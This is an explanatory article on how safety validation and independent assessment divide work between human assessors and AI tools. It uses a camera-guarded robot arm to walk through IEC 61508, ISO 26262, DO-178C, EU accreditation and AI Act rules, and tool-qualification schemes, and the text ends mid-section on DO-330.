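# Dividing safety validation between independent human assessors and AI tools

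## What safety validation and independent assessment are

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose safety depends on a control system working correctly. Examples include train brakes, shutdown valves in refineries, and sensors that halt a press when someone reaches inside. The base standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, and several industries have related standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61511 for process plants. These standards require developers to produce evidence that a system is acceptably safe. For higher risks, they also require someone independent of the developers to judge that evidence.

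AI software now does some of this work: it lists hazards, drafts safety requirements, reviews documents and tests systems. Standards committees, regulators and manufacturers therefore have to decide how far anyone may rely on its output and which tasks to leave to people. That decision depends on what the tasks are, and most of them can be illustrated with a single machine.

### A robot arm and three cameras

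*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm fixed in the middle of a production hall. Trained workers walk around it, sometimes carrying boxes, and driverless carts bring goods. A cage or a light barrier would protect the workers but slow production, partly because a light barrier cannot tell a cart from a person. So the team, at a Fraunhofer research institute in Munich, mounted three cameras on the ceiling of its test hall and used a neural network to look for people. The arm stops if the network detects a person and keeps working if it detects only a cart.

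Stopping the arm is a safety function, which is an action a control system takes to put or keep equipment in a safe state when a particular hazardous event threatens. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety here means freedom from intolerable risk, so some risk always remains.

Work on the cell starts with hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could hurt someone. The obvious hazard here is the arm hitting a worker. According to slides from the IEC (2022), engineers use the hazard analysis to determine what the safety function has to do, and the risk assessment to determine how reliably it has to do it. Kurzidem and colleagues used two machinery standards, ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1, to derive a top-level requirement that a forceful collision between arm and worker be improbable. They then split this requirement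 into smaller goals. The goal for the neural network was a sufficiently low rate of false negatives, which are cases where it misses a person who is present.

That requirement holds only within stated operating conditions. The team assumed, for instance, that workers walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second and move their limbs no faster than 2 metres per second. These are assumptions of use, conditions that must hold for the safety claim to be valid. If a worker runs towards the arm, the claim no longer applies.

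"Sufficiently low" must also be expressed as a number. That number depends on the grade of rigour required, which is set according to the risk. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, ISO 26262 has automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, and ISO 13849 has performance levels a to e. The Fraunhofer team worked to performance level b, the second-lowest, and translated it into fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of operation.

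The team's design paired the network with a conventional motion detector as a fallback for people the network fails to recognise. But a motion detector also responds to carts, so wiring it directly to the stop would bring back the interruptions the AI was meant to avoid. It also offers little help with someone standing still.

### Verification, validation and assessment

Engineers have separate words for the checks that follow, and the differences matter for deciding who does what.

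| Activity | Question | In the robot cell | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does this piece of work meet the requirements set for it? | Count the network's misses on labelled images | The project team, often a colleague of whoever did the work |
| Validation | Do the requirements and the finished system achieve safety in the intended use? | Walk, crouch and carry boxes near the installed arm, and look for dangers that the requirements omit | The manufacturer or integrator, preferably through someone who did not design the safety function |
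| Independent safety assessment | Does all the evidence together show that the system is safe enough? | Read the whole argument, challenge it, then accept or reject it | An assessor separate from those who did the work |

The Fraunhofer measurement is an example of verification, and its result depends on what was in the test set. The network missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people in the set's 2,520 camera frames, or about 25 per cent. The team deliberately filled the set with hard cases, including hidden and fully covered people, so the figure overstates how often the network would miss someone on an ordinary day, but the network still falls far short of the target.

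Kurzidem and colleagues then proposed combining the results from consecutive frames. If the network misses a person in one frame with probability 0.2518, and each frame is an independent trial, the probability of missing the same person in nine frames in a row is 0.2518 to the ninth power, or about 4 in a million. Nine is the smallest number of frames that brings the probability below the target of 10 in a million.

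The calculation has two weaknesses. The more serious one, which Kurzidem and colleagues point out, is that it works only if the misses are statistically independent, and they may not be. One of their pictures shows a person bending down to tie a shoe, and if the network fails on that posture in one frame, it will probably fail on it in the next eight. The second weakness is that the result is a probability per group of nine frames, whereas the target is a rate per hour. If a person stays in view and the system makes one nine-frame decision every second, or 3,600 an hour, the expected number of misses is about 0.015 an hour, more than a thousand times the target. Many of those misses would be harmless, because the arm might be idle or out of reach, but someone has to work out how many before the result can be compared with the target.

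Validation covers the installed system rather than a single component. IEC 61508 uses the word narrowly, to mean showing that the system meets its safety requirements specification in all respects. Full safety validation also requires demonstrating that the requirements themselves are sufficient for safe behaviour, as the University of York describes in *Validation of safety requirements*. If nobody had written a requirement about loose parts, a detector could meet every requirement about collisions and the arm could still fling a loose part across the hall. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from a British industry group called the 61508 Association, cites work by the UK's safety regulator that traced almost half of serious hazardous incidents to errors in specification.

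The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given use. For the robot cell, the argument would start with the collision hazard, then cover the requirement, the operating limits and the test results. It would also have to include either a justification for the nine-frame calculation or a replacement for it.

An assessor then carries out a functional safety assessment, which IEC 61508 defines as an investigation, based on evidence, to judge the functional safety achieved. An audit, by contrast, checks whether people followed the planned procedures, not whether the result is safe. Because the standard defines validation narrowly, the assessor also judges whether the requirements are complete, consistent and sufficient. In its guide, the 61508 Association advises holding assessments after the requirements, after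 the design, and after installation and validation, because a fault found just before start-up is expensive to fix. At the end, the assessor recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. According to the guide, assessors need to know the field well enough to notice what is missing, because the most serious failings tend to lie in areas that nobody addressed.

The assessor must be more independent at higher integrity levels, ranging from an independent person to an independent organisation in the IEC 61508 table given in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, notes that under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, a person independent of the designer should also carry out validation. The same edition allows AI in safety-related controls but adds no requirements specific to AI.

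When the 61508 Association wrote its guide, the main machinery standards did not explicitly require an independent assessment, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation does for some products. According to the European Parliament's summary, third-party assessment is compulsory for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is debatable whether that wording covers a network like the one in the robot cell if its maker freezes it before delivery. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* gives 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation starts to apply. It also reproduces amendments from July 2026 under which the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

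### Where the AI sits

In the robot cell, the AI is part of the safety function, but it could be used elsewhere. The usual classification comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that also circulates as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its scope covers three cases.

AI may work inside the safety function, as the person detector does. The report's example is a warehouse robot whose cameras feed a neural network. The network estimates distances, and conventional software turns these into a three-dimensional view and checks for a violation. The motor stops if there is a violation. Only the network and its output need special treatment, and engineers can validate the rest under existing standards.

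Alternatively, a conventional safety function may guard a machine that AI controls. A neural network might plan a robot arm's movements while an ordinary sensor cuts the power whenever anything comes close. The network's movement errors then don't make the machine unsafe, provided the safety function works. All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots* describes a sensor rated SIL 2 that could fill this role, as long as its processing is conventional.

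Finally, engineers may use AI to design and develop a safety function that does not run AI itself. A language model might draft the hazard list for the robot cell or write code for the emergency stop. The model's errors reach the machine only through documents, code and test results that people accept. TR 5469 grades all these uses by their effect on the safety function. ISO and the IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440. Its scope, as published by BSI, the British standards body, widens this last case to using AI to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* listing of April 2026 still showed at least one part of TS 22440 as a committee draft.

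An AI tool is AI that helps to develop, check or assess a system. The division of labour between people and AI concerns these tools, and whether the system being assessed contains AI is a separate matter. For example, a person can assess a neural network without any AI tool, and a language model can review the safety case for a simple relay circuit. However, learned systems are harder to validate, which adds to the work that people might want to hand over to AI tools.

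### Why learned systems are hard to validate

The first difficulty is the lack of an exact specification. Engineers use machine learning when they cannot write down an exact rule, such as one for what a person looks like to a ceiling camera. TR 5469 explains that the selection of training data takes the place of a formal specification. A conventional program might have a numbered requirement to detect crouching people, with code and a test that trace back to it. In a trained network, the nearest equivalent is a set of pictures of people crouching, and including them in the data does not guarantee that the network learned from them.

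Engineers also cannot treat each danger separately. In conventional software, they usually design protective measures that do not interfere with one another, then test them one at a time. If the Fraunhofer team retrained its network on more pictures of crouching workers, the change could also affect how well it detects workers carrying boxes, so the team would have to repeat the earlier tests. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task, makes any earlier validation obsolete because it changes the model's internal weights.

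Testing also covers less of a learned model's behaviour. Testers of ordinary software work from the structure of the problem and the structure of the code, and because the two roughly correspond, a moderate number of tests can cover much of the software's behaviour. Most learned models lack that correspondence, and running more tests is a poor substitute for it. By observation alone, it takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for a single robot cell, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The same calculation applies to conventional systems, but their engineers can also rely on inspecting the design, and inspection reveals much less about a neural network.

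A network that passes validation can also become inadequate later. In data drift, the images stop resembling the training data, for example because cameras age, the lighting changes with the seasons, or the factory issues new protective suits. In concept drift, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that judges the minimum safe distance between an operator and a machine. If someone speeds up the machine and the model does not account for it, the old distance is no longer safe, even though the sensor readings are the same.

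One partial remedy in TR 5469 is to tie the test data to the hazard analysis. Engineers check that every dangerous scenario has matching data, that the data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, that there are enough varied examples, and that results stay stable under small changes to the input. These checks don't help with scenarios missing from the hazard analysis. The word "validation" can also mislead, because machine-learning engineers use it for a check during training on whether the model has converged. A developer who reports that a network has passed validation may mean only that training has converged.

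Certification is still possible. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a SIL 1 certificate for an AI camera sensor that stops machinery when it detects a person. SIL 1 is the lowest of the four levels. The announcement gives no detection rates, so the sensor's performance cannot be compared with the Fraunhofer results.

### Who may find, check, judge and sign

The allocation question is which of these tasks an AI tool may perform, and on what terms. In the robot cell, someone has to find the hazards, including the worker in a fire-protection suit whom the network does not recognise. Someone also has to check the work, for example by comparing the network's output with the labels on 7,532 people, and judge whether the nine-frame argument is good enough. Finally, someone has to sign the verdict and accept responsibility for it.

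Mistakes are easier to find in some tasks than in others. A count of missed people has a right answer, which a second count can confirm. Someone reviewing a list of hazards can rule out an unnecessary entry in a few minutes, but has no entry to check when a hazard is missing. Checking only the arithmetic of the nine-frame argument would not reveal its doubtful premise, because the arithmetic is correct. A signature adds no evidence, but it identifies a person or organisation that an injured worker, a court or a regulator can hold to account.

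Assigning each task to a person or a tool is also not enough, because the tasks depend on one another. If a language model drafts the hazard list and the engineers build their test set from it, the tests will omit any hazard that the list omits. An assessor who reads only the resulting safety case may find it complete and consistent, and sign it.

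## What standards and accreditation rules reserve for independent people

The main functional safety standards separate the people who judge a system from those who built it. They differ on how independent the separate party must be and whether it must be a person. A colleague from another project may be enough for a low-risk system, while the riskiest systems need an assessor from a separate organisation. The aviation software standard accepts a tool in place of a second person for some checks. None of these standards provides for a tool to make the final decision that a system is safe enough.

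### Another person, department or organisation

IEC 61508 bases how independent the assessor must be on the safety integrity level. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, quotes the table from the standard's 2010 edition and explains how to read it.

| Highest SIL in the system | Minimum independence of the assessor | More appropriate in some projects |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | No stricter option listed |
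| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | No stricter option exists |

Reasons to choose the stricter option at SIL 2 or SIL 3 include a complex design, new technology and a company's lack of experience with similar systems. A neural network in a safety function would usually involve at least one of these.

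The Fraunhofer robot cell would be at the bottom of the table because its target failure rate is the upper limit for SIL 1. Under IEC 61508, one competent person from outside the project could assess the cell, even if that person worked for the same company as the project team.

An "independent organisation" can also be part of the same company as the developers. According to IEC guidance reproduced in *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, from the automation company Omron, a large company may use its own staff if they have the right skills and are separate from the main developers in management and other resources. So even SIL 4 does not automatically require a certificate from an outside company. A small company may still have to hire an outsider if everyone with the right skills works on the project.

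Companies often bring in outsiders anyway. Lundteigen (2026) describes a typical assessment in *Functional Safety*, a course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. One or two people spend a few days preparing, then one or two days on the visit and interviews. They sample the main documents, such as the hazard study, the safety requirements and the integrity-level calculations, and question the people who wrote them. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, describes five stages at which a company can hold an assessment, and the one before start-up is compulsory.

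An assessor who has a few days and only a sample of the documents could benefit from a tool that reads all of them. Lundteigen's sample checklist includes questions the tool could help answer, such as whether anyone has calculated the response times for the various hazardous events. But the assessor also has to decide whether the project chose suitable methods and whether it overlooked anything, and finding the right page does not settle either question.

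ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, requires three kinds of "confirmation measures": reviews of individual documents, an audit of the process, and a functional safety assessment. According to the automotive technology site 42how, the assessment has to consider the results of the reviews and the audit. The standard grades the independence of whoever carries out each measure from I0 to I3, depending on the ASIL and the item under review. I0 recommends the measure and I1 requires it, but in both cases the person must not be the author of the work. I2 calls for someone from another team, who reports to a different direct superior. I3 calls for someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product, but this person can come from another department of the same car maker as well as from another organisation.

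In rail, an independent safety assessor judges the supplier's safety case under the signalling standard EN 50129. EU law sets a stricter condition for the bodies that check rail products before they go on the market. *Conformity Assessment Bodies*, a chapter of the rail interoperability directive, says such a body must be a third party, independent of the organisation or manufacturer whose product it assesses. A body that belongs to an industry association can still qualify if it demonstrates that it is independent and has no conflict of interest. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, also calls for independent assessment of the safety case.

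All these grades depend on who manages the people involved, who pays them and who can overrule them, not on which software they use. A project team and its assessor could work for unconnected companies and satisfy the strictest grade, yet still ask the same language model which hazards are missing.

### Where a tool can replace a second person

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software meets their requirements. It lists objectives for the software project rather than grading an assessor, and the applicant must meet some of them "with independence". The number depends on how severe a failure would be. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, counts 33 such objectives out of 71 at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. At the lower levels, it counts 21 of 69 at level B, 8 of 62 at level C and 5 of 26 at level D.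 Other published counts differ by a few.

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. According to the summary in LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, someone other than an item's developer must verify it, but the applicant may use a tool to do the equivalent of that human check. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure corrective action.

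The tool clause reflects the purpose of independence, which is meant to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. Suppose a requirement refers to altitude, meaning height above the ground, and a programmer reads it as height above sea level. If the same programmer writes the tests, the code will pass. A second person working from the requirement may read it correctly and find the error. For this reason, whoever writes tests from the low-level requirements, the detailed ones that programmers code from, must not have written the code. The programmer can write tests from the high-level requirements, because more people usually take part in developing those. The second person can work for the same company as the programmer and report to the same manager.

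Some tools serve this purpose well. A coverage analyser records which parts of the code ran during the tests. It does not have to interpret the word "altitude", and it counts more reliably than a person would. LDRA, which sells such tools, goes further and argues that a properly qualified tool can meet the independence requirement without separate staff. (Qualification under the companion standard DO-330 means producing evidence that the tool deserves this trust. For the two most demanding levels, the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) adds that a tool's developers should not write the cases for testing it in its working environment.)

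But a tool can also reproduce the error that independence should catch. LDRA gives the example of model-based development, in which engineers generate code from a model and often check it with the same modelling tools. The code may match the model perfectly even though the model has a quantity reversed relative to the real world. LDRA therefore considers additional checks against the requirements especially important. A language model that writes both the code and the tests raises a similar problem, because the same misreading of "altitude" may appear in both.

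DO-178C dates from 2011, long before language models could review software, and its definition of independence neither permits nor excludes them. Anyone who proposes to use one has to show that it is equivalent to human verification, which is much easier for some tasks than for others. An engineer can compare a coverage count with a known answer. But competent reviewers disagree about whether a requirement is ambiguous, so it is not obvious what the tool should be equivalent to on that task.

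The clause also applies only to verification activities. The applicant can use a tool to count coverage, but a certification authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, still audits the project as it proceeds and decides whether to approve the software. IEC 61508 sets its grades of independence for that later kind of judgement, the functional safety assessment, and has no similar clause that would let a tool count as an independent person.

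In the robot cell, a tool could recount the network's misses, and this would fit DO-178C's idea of independence as long as the tool was separate from the one that produced the original count. A good tool would probably also flag the doubt about the nine-frame argument's premise, but the human assessor has to decide whether that doubt is serious enough to reject the argument and the safety case.

### When certifiers use AI

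Certification companies, test laboratories and inspection firms can use AI tools, just as developers can. These organisations are called conformity assessment bodies, and an accreditation body checks that they are competent and impartial. In March 2026 the British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, published a joint bulletin, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*.

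The bulletin interprets existing standards, including ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products, and adds no requirements. The requirements in these standards mostly apply regardless of the technology used. UKAS and DAkkS reject a single set of rules for all AI. They ask each body to consider what kind of AI it uses, where in the assessment it uses it, and how much it relies on the output. The body then works through the relevant standard clause by clause to see which requirements apply. The bulletin distinguishes three roles for AI, based on how much the body relies on it.

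**Administrative support** covers uses where the AI has no effect on any decision about conformity, such as translating routine emails. The body mainly has to protect confidential information and prevent the system from being used for anything else. The same translation software would need far more scrutiny if it were used on a manufacturer's technical documents, because a mistranslated temperature limit could change the conformity decision.

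When AI provides **advice or decision support**, it contributes to the assessment, for example by reading a safety file and pointing out gaps. The body must validate the system, and its staff must be competent to notice errors. It also needs a process to counter automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should not. Depending on the case, it may have to check results against its established procedures and tell potential customers that it uses AI in evaluations.

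UKAS and DAkkS do not allow the bodies they accredit to delegate review and decision to AI, although AI may support determination. In ISO/IEC 17000, "determination" is the work that produces the evidence, such as tests and inspections. "Review" is the check that this evidence is suitable and sufficient, and "decision" is the conclusion on whether the product conforms.

The bulletin can include such a firm prohibition without adding new requirements because the standards already assign these tasks to people. ISO/IEC 17065, for instance, requires the certification body to assign at least one person who took no part in the evaluation to review the results. Where a standard gives the decision to a competent person, UKAS and DAkkS conclude that an autonomous AI system cannot replace that person, whatever its technical specifications.

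The prohibition is therefore not based on evidence about accuracy. Even a tool that found more defects than any human certifier could not issue the decision unless standards committees revised the standards. UKAS and DAkkS acknowledge this by limiting their statement to "current accreditation frameworks".

Accredited bodies also have to tell their accreditation body when they adopt AI. This follows from their existing duty to report significant changes to equipment, resources or procedures. The notification must cover at least:

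- what the AI system does, what data or knowledge its makers trained it on, and how it works
- where in the assessment process the body uses it
- how far the body relies on it

The accreditation body can then decide whether more checks are needed. The joint bulletin and DAkkS's summary describe notification as compulsory, while the covering note, UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), calls it an expectation. The request for training data may be hard to meet, because a certifier that rents a commercial language model usually knows little about what went into it.

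To validate an AI tool, a certifier could run it on old files in which its staff had found defects, then count how many of those defects the tool finds. UKAS and DAkkS set no pass mark for such a test, and refer the bodies they accredit to more technical standards for accuracy, transparency and robustness. They suggest stricter, continuous validation for systems that keep learning during use. They do not say whether a supplier's update to a rented model counts as a change that the body has to report.

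Advice and delegation are also harder to tell apart than the categories suggest. If an AI tool reads an entire safety file, drafts the reasons and recommends approval, and a certifier signs after two minutes, a person has formally made the decision. That signature would probably fail the bulletin's requirements for competence and effective oversight, but the bulletin does not specify how much of the evidence the certifier must examine personally. UKAS plans to add case studies to the bulletin over the following year, which could help clarify this.

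The bulletin applies only to accredited bodies. A car maker's employee who meets the I3 grade of ISO 26262 does not need accreditation to assess the company's own system, so the bulletin does not restrict that person's use of AI. It also does not apply to the engineers who wrote the safety case.

### When EU law requires an outside body

The EU AI Act places its heaviest product requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Before selling one, the provider has to show that the system meets these requirements. In some cases the provider can do this itself, which the Act calls internal control. In others it needs a notified body, a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated.

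In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and postponed these obligations, citing missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. None of the high-risk requirements applied yet in early December 2026. The following table combines the amended rules with the unchanged parts of the European Commission's *Article 43*.

| AI system | Who assesses conformity | Requirements apply from |
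|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems that the Act lists as high-risk | The provider may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, including safety components in gas, water and electricity supply | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the law for that product requires, with the AI requirements added to the assessment | 2 August 2028 |
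| AI safety components in machinery, road vehicles, rail and aviation | Whoever the law for that sector requires; the Act's own assessment procedure does not apply | For machinery, new AI requirements by 2 August 2028; for the others, dates depend on sector law |

Harmonised standards are European standards, and a product that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission can adopt common specifications as a substitute when such standards are missing.

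The EU AI Act lets providers assess some high-risk systems themselves. For example, an AI system that keeps pressure in a gas network within safe limits could be high-risk and still not need a notified body. According to VDE, a German technology association, a provider using this internal control procedure checks its own documentation, confirms that the system meets the requirements and maintains quality management over the system's whole life. If the provider also follows IEC 61508, it still needs at least an independent person to assess the safety function.

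For lifts, medical devices and similar products, the Act treats an AI safety component as high-risk only if the law requires third-party assessment of the product. Some of the laws that require this assessment still let manufacturers assess products themselves when they follow harmonised standards. The July amendment keeps that option open, provided that the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Manufacturers can make little use of the option until those standards or specifications exist.

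In July 2026, the amendment moved machinery from the group with lifts to the group with vehicles, trains and aircraft. The robot cell's maker therefore has to consult the Machinery Regulation, including its rule on third-party assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour".

The regulation does not define that term. Cristal Standards (2025) point out that it could mean only systems that continue to learn after delivery, or also systems that adapted their parameters during training and then stopped. Most machine learning products are of the second kind.

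If a frozen network falls outside the category, its maker may not need third-party assessment at all. The network might also be exempt from the new AI requirements that the Commission has to write for high-risk machinery, because the AI Act's definition of high-risk depends on compulsory third-party assessment. A narrow reading of the category would leave many camera systems that protect workers subject only to the general machinery requirements.

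Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, the provider can avoid this by specifying the changes in advance and documenting them at the first assessment. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can usually keep selling that model without a new certificate until it makes a significant change to the design.

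Where the Act does require a notified body, it demands more separation than IEC 61508. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires the body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the AI systems it assesses. Its managers and assessors must not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI, or do consultancy work that could conflict with their independence. An in-house department therefore could not qualify to assess its own company's product, no matter how separate its management was.

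Article 31 also requires a notified body to have permanent access to enough staff who know the relevant types of AI, and to be able to evaluate any work that outsiders do for it. The July amendment adds codes that limit each designation to particular technologies, including separate codes for systems that process text, systems that process images and video, and generative AI. A body with experience only of text systems should therefore not end up assessing a vision system.

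These conditions apply to the body and its staff, and set no specific limits on the AI tools that the body uses in its own work. A notified body may use a high-risk AI system that it has assessed if its operations require that system, so buying an ordinary AI tool from a company whose products it assesses would probably not end its legal independence. The Act's rules on safety components generally do not cover a language model that drafts a hazard list, because the model does not become part of the product. In Germany, the clearest limit on using AI in an accredited body's judgements comes from the accreditation standards as DAkkS interprets them.

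### What a certificate covers

Even a certificate from an independent body may not cover the product itself. On 27 August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The specification supplements ISO 26262 on matters such as datasets, models, training processes and behaviour in operation. The customer was the product development and research centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese state-owned car maker.

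The certificate covers the centre's management processes and is evidence that the centre has a suitable way of organising its work on AI safety. It does not certify a vehicle, and the announcement includes no test results for any AI model. A pedestrian detector developed under those processes could still perform badly at night.

An assessor cannot inspect every decision that went into a training set, so a process certificate helps by confirming that the developer has a sound procedure for choosing data and handling changes. This makes the certificate closer to an audit than to a functional safety assessment. TÜV Rheinland offers product certification as a separate service, and the SIL 1 certificate that Invanta announced for its camera sensor is an example of a product certificate.

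A buyer who sees "ISO/PAS 8800 certified" therefore has to find out what the certifier examined. Before Dongfeng could use its certificate to support a safety claim about a particular car, someone would have to examine that car's data, model and test results. ISO 26262's independence rules would apply to that person.

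## How standards classify AI tools used in safety work

The rules on independence put few limits on the software that engineers and assessors use. Functional safety standards deal with software tools separately, through tool classification, which determines how much confidence a project needs in a tool before relying on it. These schemes were written with compilers, test harnesses and code checkers in mind, and most of the rules are older than language models.

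The schemes differ in detail, but they all consider what an error in the tool could do to the product and whether something else would catch the error first. A compiler that drops a line from an emergency-stop routine puts a fault into the machine, while a coverage analyser that overcounts adds no fault but can hide an existing one. A tool needs little evidence if its errors are harmless or engineers will reliably catch them. Otherwise, its user has to produce enough evidence to qualify it.

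Two hypothetical tools for the robot cell make the schemes easier to compare. One is a language model that drafts safety requirements from the hazard analysis. It might write that the arm must stop within 0.5 seconds when the correct figure is 0.3, or leave out a requirement. The other is an AI test evaluator that marks each test as passed or failed based on its logs and video. It might pass a test in which the arm stopped too late.

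### IEC 61508: T1 to T3

IEC 61508 defines three classes of "off-line support tools", which engineers use during development and which do not run in the safety system. El-Sayed (2024) gives the definitions and examples in *IEC 61508*, a presentation from the testing company UL Solutions.

| Class | What the tool can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output cannot contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code | Text editor; requirements tool that does not generate code |
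| T2 | It supports testing or verification, so it can miss a defect but cannot create one in the code | Coverage analyser; static analysis tool |
| T3 | Its output can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code | Optimising compiler |

AbsInt, a maker of code analysis tools, notes that T2 and T3 tools need a specification of their behavior. For a T3 tool, the user also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation.

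The test evaluator belongs in T2. The requirements drafter is harder to place. It is T1 according to the examples, because it is a requirements tool that generates no code, but T3 according to the definitions, because its output contributes indirectly to the code. If it drafts a wrong stopping time, a programmer who codes from that draft will put the wrong time into the machine. The examples come from the 2010 edition, when a requirements tool typically stored and linked sentences that people had written, whereas a tool that writes the sentences itself can introduce its own errors.

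The difference matters because a T1 tool needs no qualification. El-Sayed criticises the standard for requiring no risk analysis of T1 tools and no safeguards against their errors, even where those errors could affect safety. He also objects that the requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not increase with the safety integrity level.

The draft third edition, as El-Sayed described it in 2024, would address both complaints. It would grade the tool's impact, the safety impact of the function (1 to 4) and the chance of detecting the tool's errors, then combine the three grades into a required level of confidence called TUS. A tool that generates content for a function with the highest safety impact would need TUS 1 if engineers detect its errors directly in its input or output, TUS 3 if they detect them only in data derived from that output, and TUS 4 if they do neither. For a function with the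 lowest safety impact, the same tool would need no TUS level in the first case and TUS 1 in the other two.

The requirements drafter would probably fall into the draft's highest impact class, which covers automated "transformation or generation" tools that can introduce errors into a safety function. Its supplier might still argue for the lowest class, which is for tools whose errors have negligible impact compared with human errors. At TUS 4, the draft highly recommends evidence about the tool's architecture and tests of its individual modules. Few users could get this evidence for a commercial language model. The enquiry on the draft finished in May 2025, according to its European record, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The draft was still unpublished in April 2026, and its details may have changed since El-Sayed's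 presentation.

### ISO 26262: impact and detection

ISO 26262 rates tool impact and tool error detection separately. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool cannot introduce an error into a safety-related item or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the manufacturer has high confidence that the tool's errors will be prevented or detected, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. Together, the two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

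| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, tools with a tool confidence level (TCL) of 2 or 3 need qualification, but TCL1 tools do not. The name is confusing because a higher TCL means the tool needs more evidence, not that there is more confidence in it.

Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* applies the method to the company's own test tool, Reactis. The company listed the ways Reactis could malfunction and rated each one. The impact was TI2 in every use case, and most use cases had at least one error rated TD3. Because the error least likely to be detected sets the level, Reactis is generally classified as TCL3, even though users would catch many of its other errors.

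Both tools for the robot cell would be TI2 if a car maker used them, because ISO 26262 has no general exemption for tools that handle requirements. Their TCL would depend on how their output is checked. An engineer who compares each drafted stopping time with the calculation will probably notice that 0.5 should be 0.3, which supports TD1 for that kind of error. But if the draft omits a requirement, the engineer has nothing to compare, so omissions are TD3 and the drafter is TCL3 unless someone separately traces every hazard to a requirement.

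So the classification applies to a tool as used in a particular process. Two companies can use the same language model on the same task and correctly assign it different levels. For the same reason, a TCL advertised by a supplier does not determine the level for every user. The contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) includes a separate clause on the validity of predetermined confidence levels and qualifications. The car maker has to confirm that the supplier's assumptions match its own use.

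The TD rating is the weak point because the standard does not define "high confidence" numerically, and a manufacturer that wants to avoid qualifying the tool makes its own estimate of how many errors its reviewers will catch. An independent person can challenge the estimate, but the standard does not require a trial with planted errors to support it.

If the tool does need qualification, ISO 26262 offers four methods. The choice among them depends on the TCL and the highest ASIL involved, and for ASIL D the standard favours the last two:

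- showing that people have used the tool successfully for the same purpose, in comparable use cases and under similar conditions
- evaluating the process by which the supplier developed the tool
- validating the tool, mainly by testing it against its requirements
- using a tool that the supplier developed to a safety standard

For a commercial language model, validation is usually the only practical option. The supplier did not develop the model to a safety standard and rarely lets outsiders inspect its development process. New versions appear every few months, so any record of successful use is short.

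### DO-330: when a tool's result replaces other checks

In aviation, a tool needs qualification when an applicant uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178C requires, unless engineers verify all of its output. DO-178C classifies the tools that need qualification by three criteria, and DO-330 sets out the evidence for each tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding and comes close to the rigour of level A flight software.

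Criterion 1 applies to a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as a code generator, because the tool could insert an error. Criterion 3 covers a tool that can at worst fail to detect an error, if the applicant claims credit only for the check the tool performs. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives the example of a code checker that compares source code with a coding standard.

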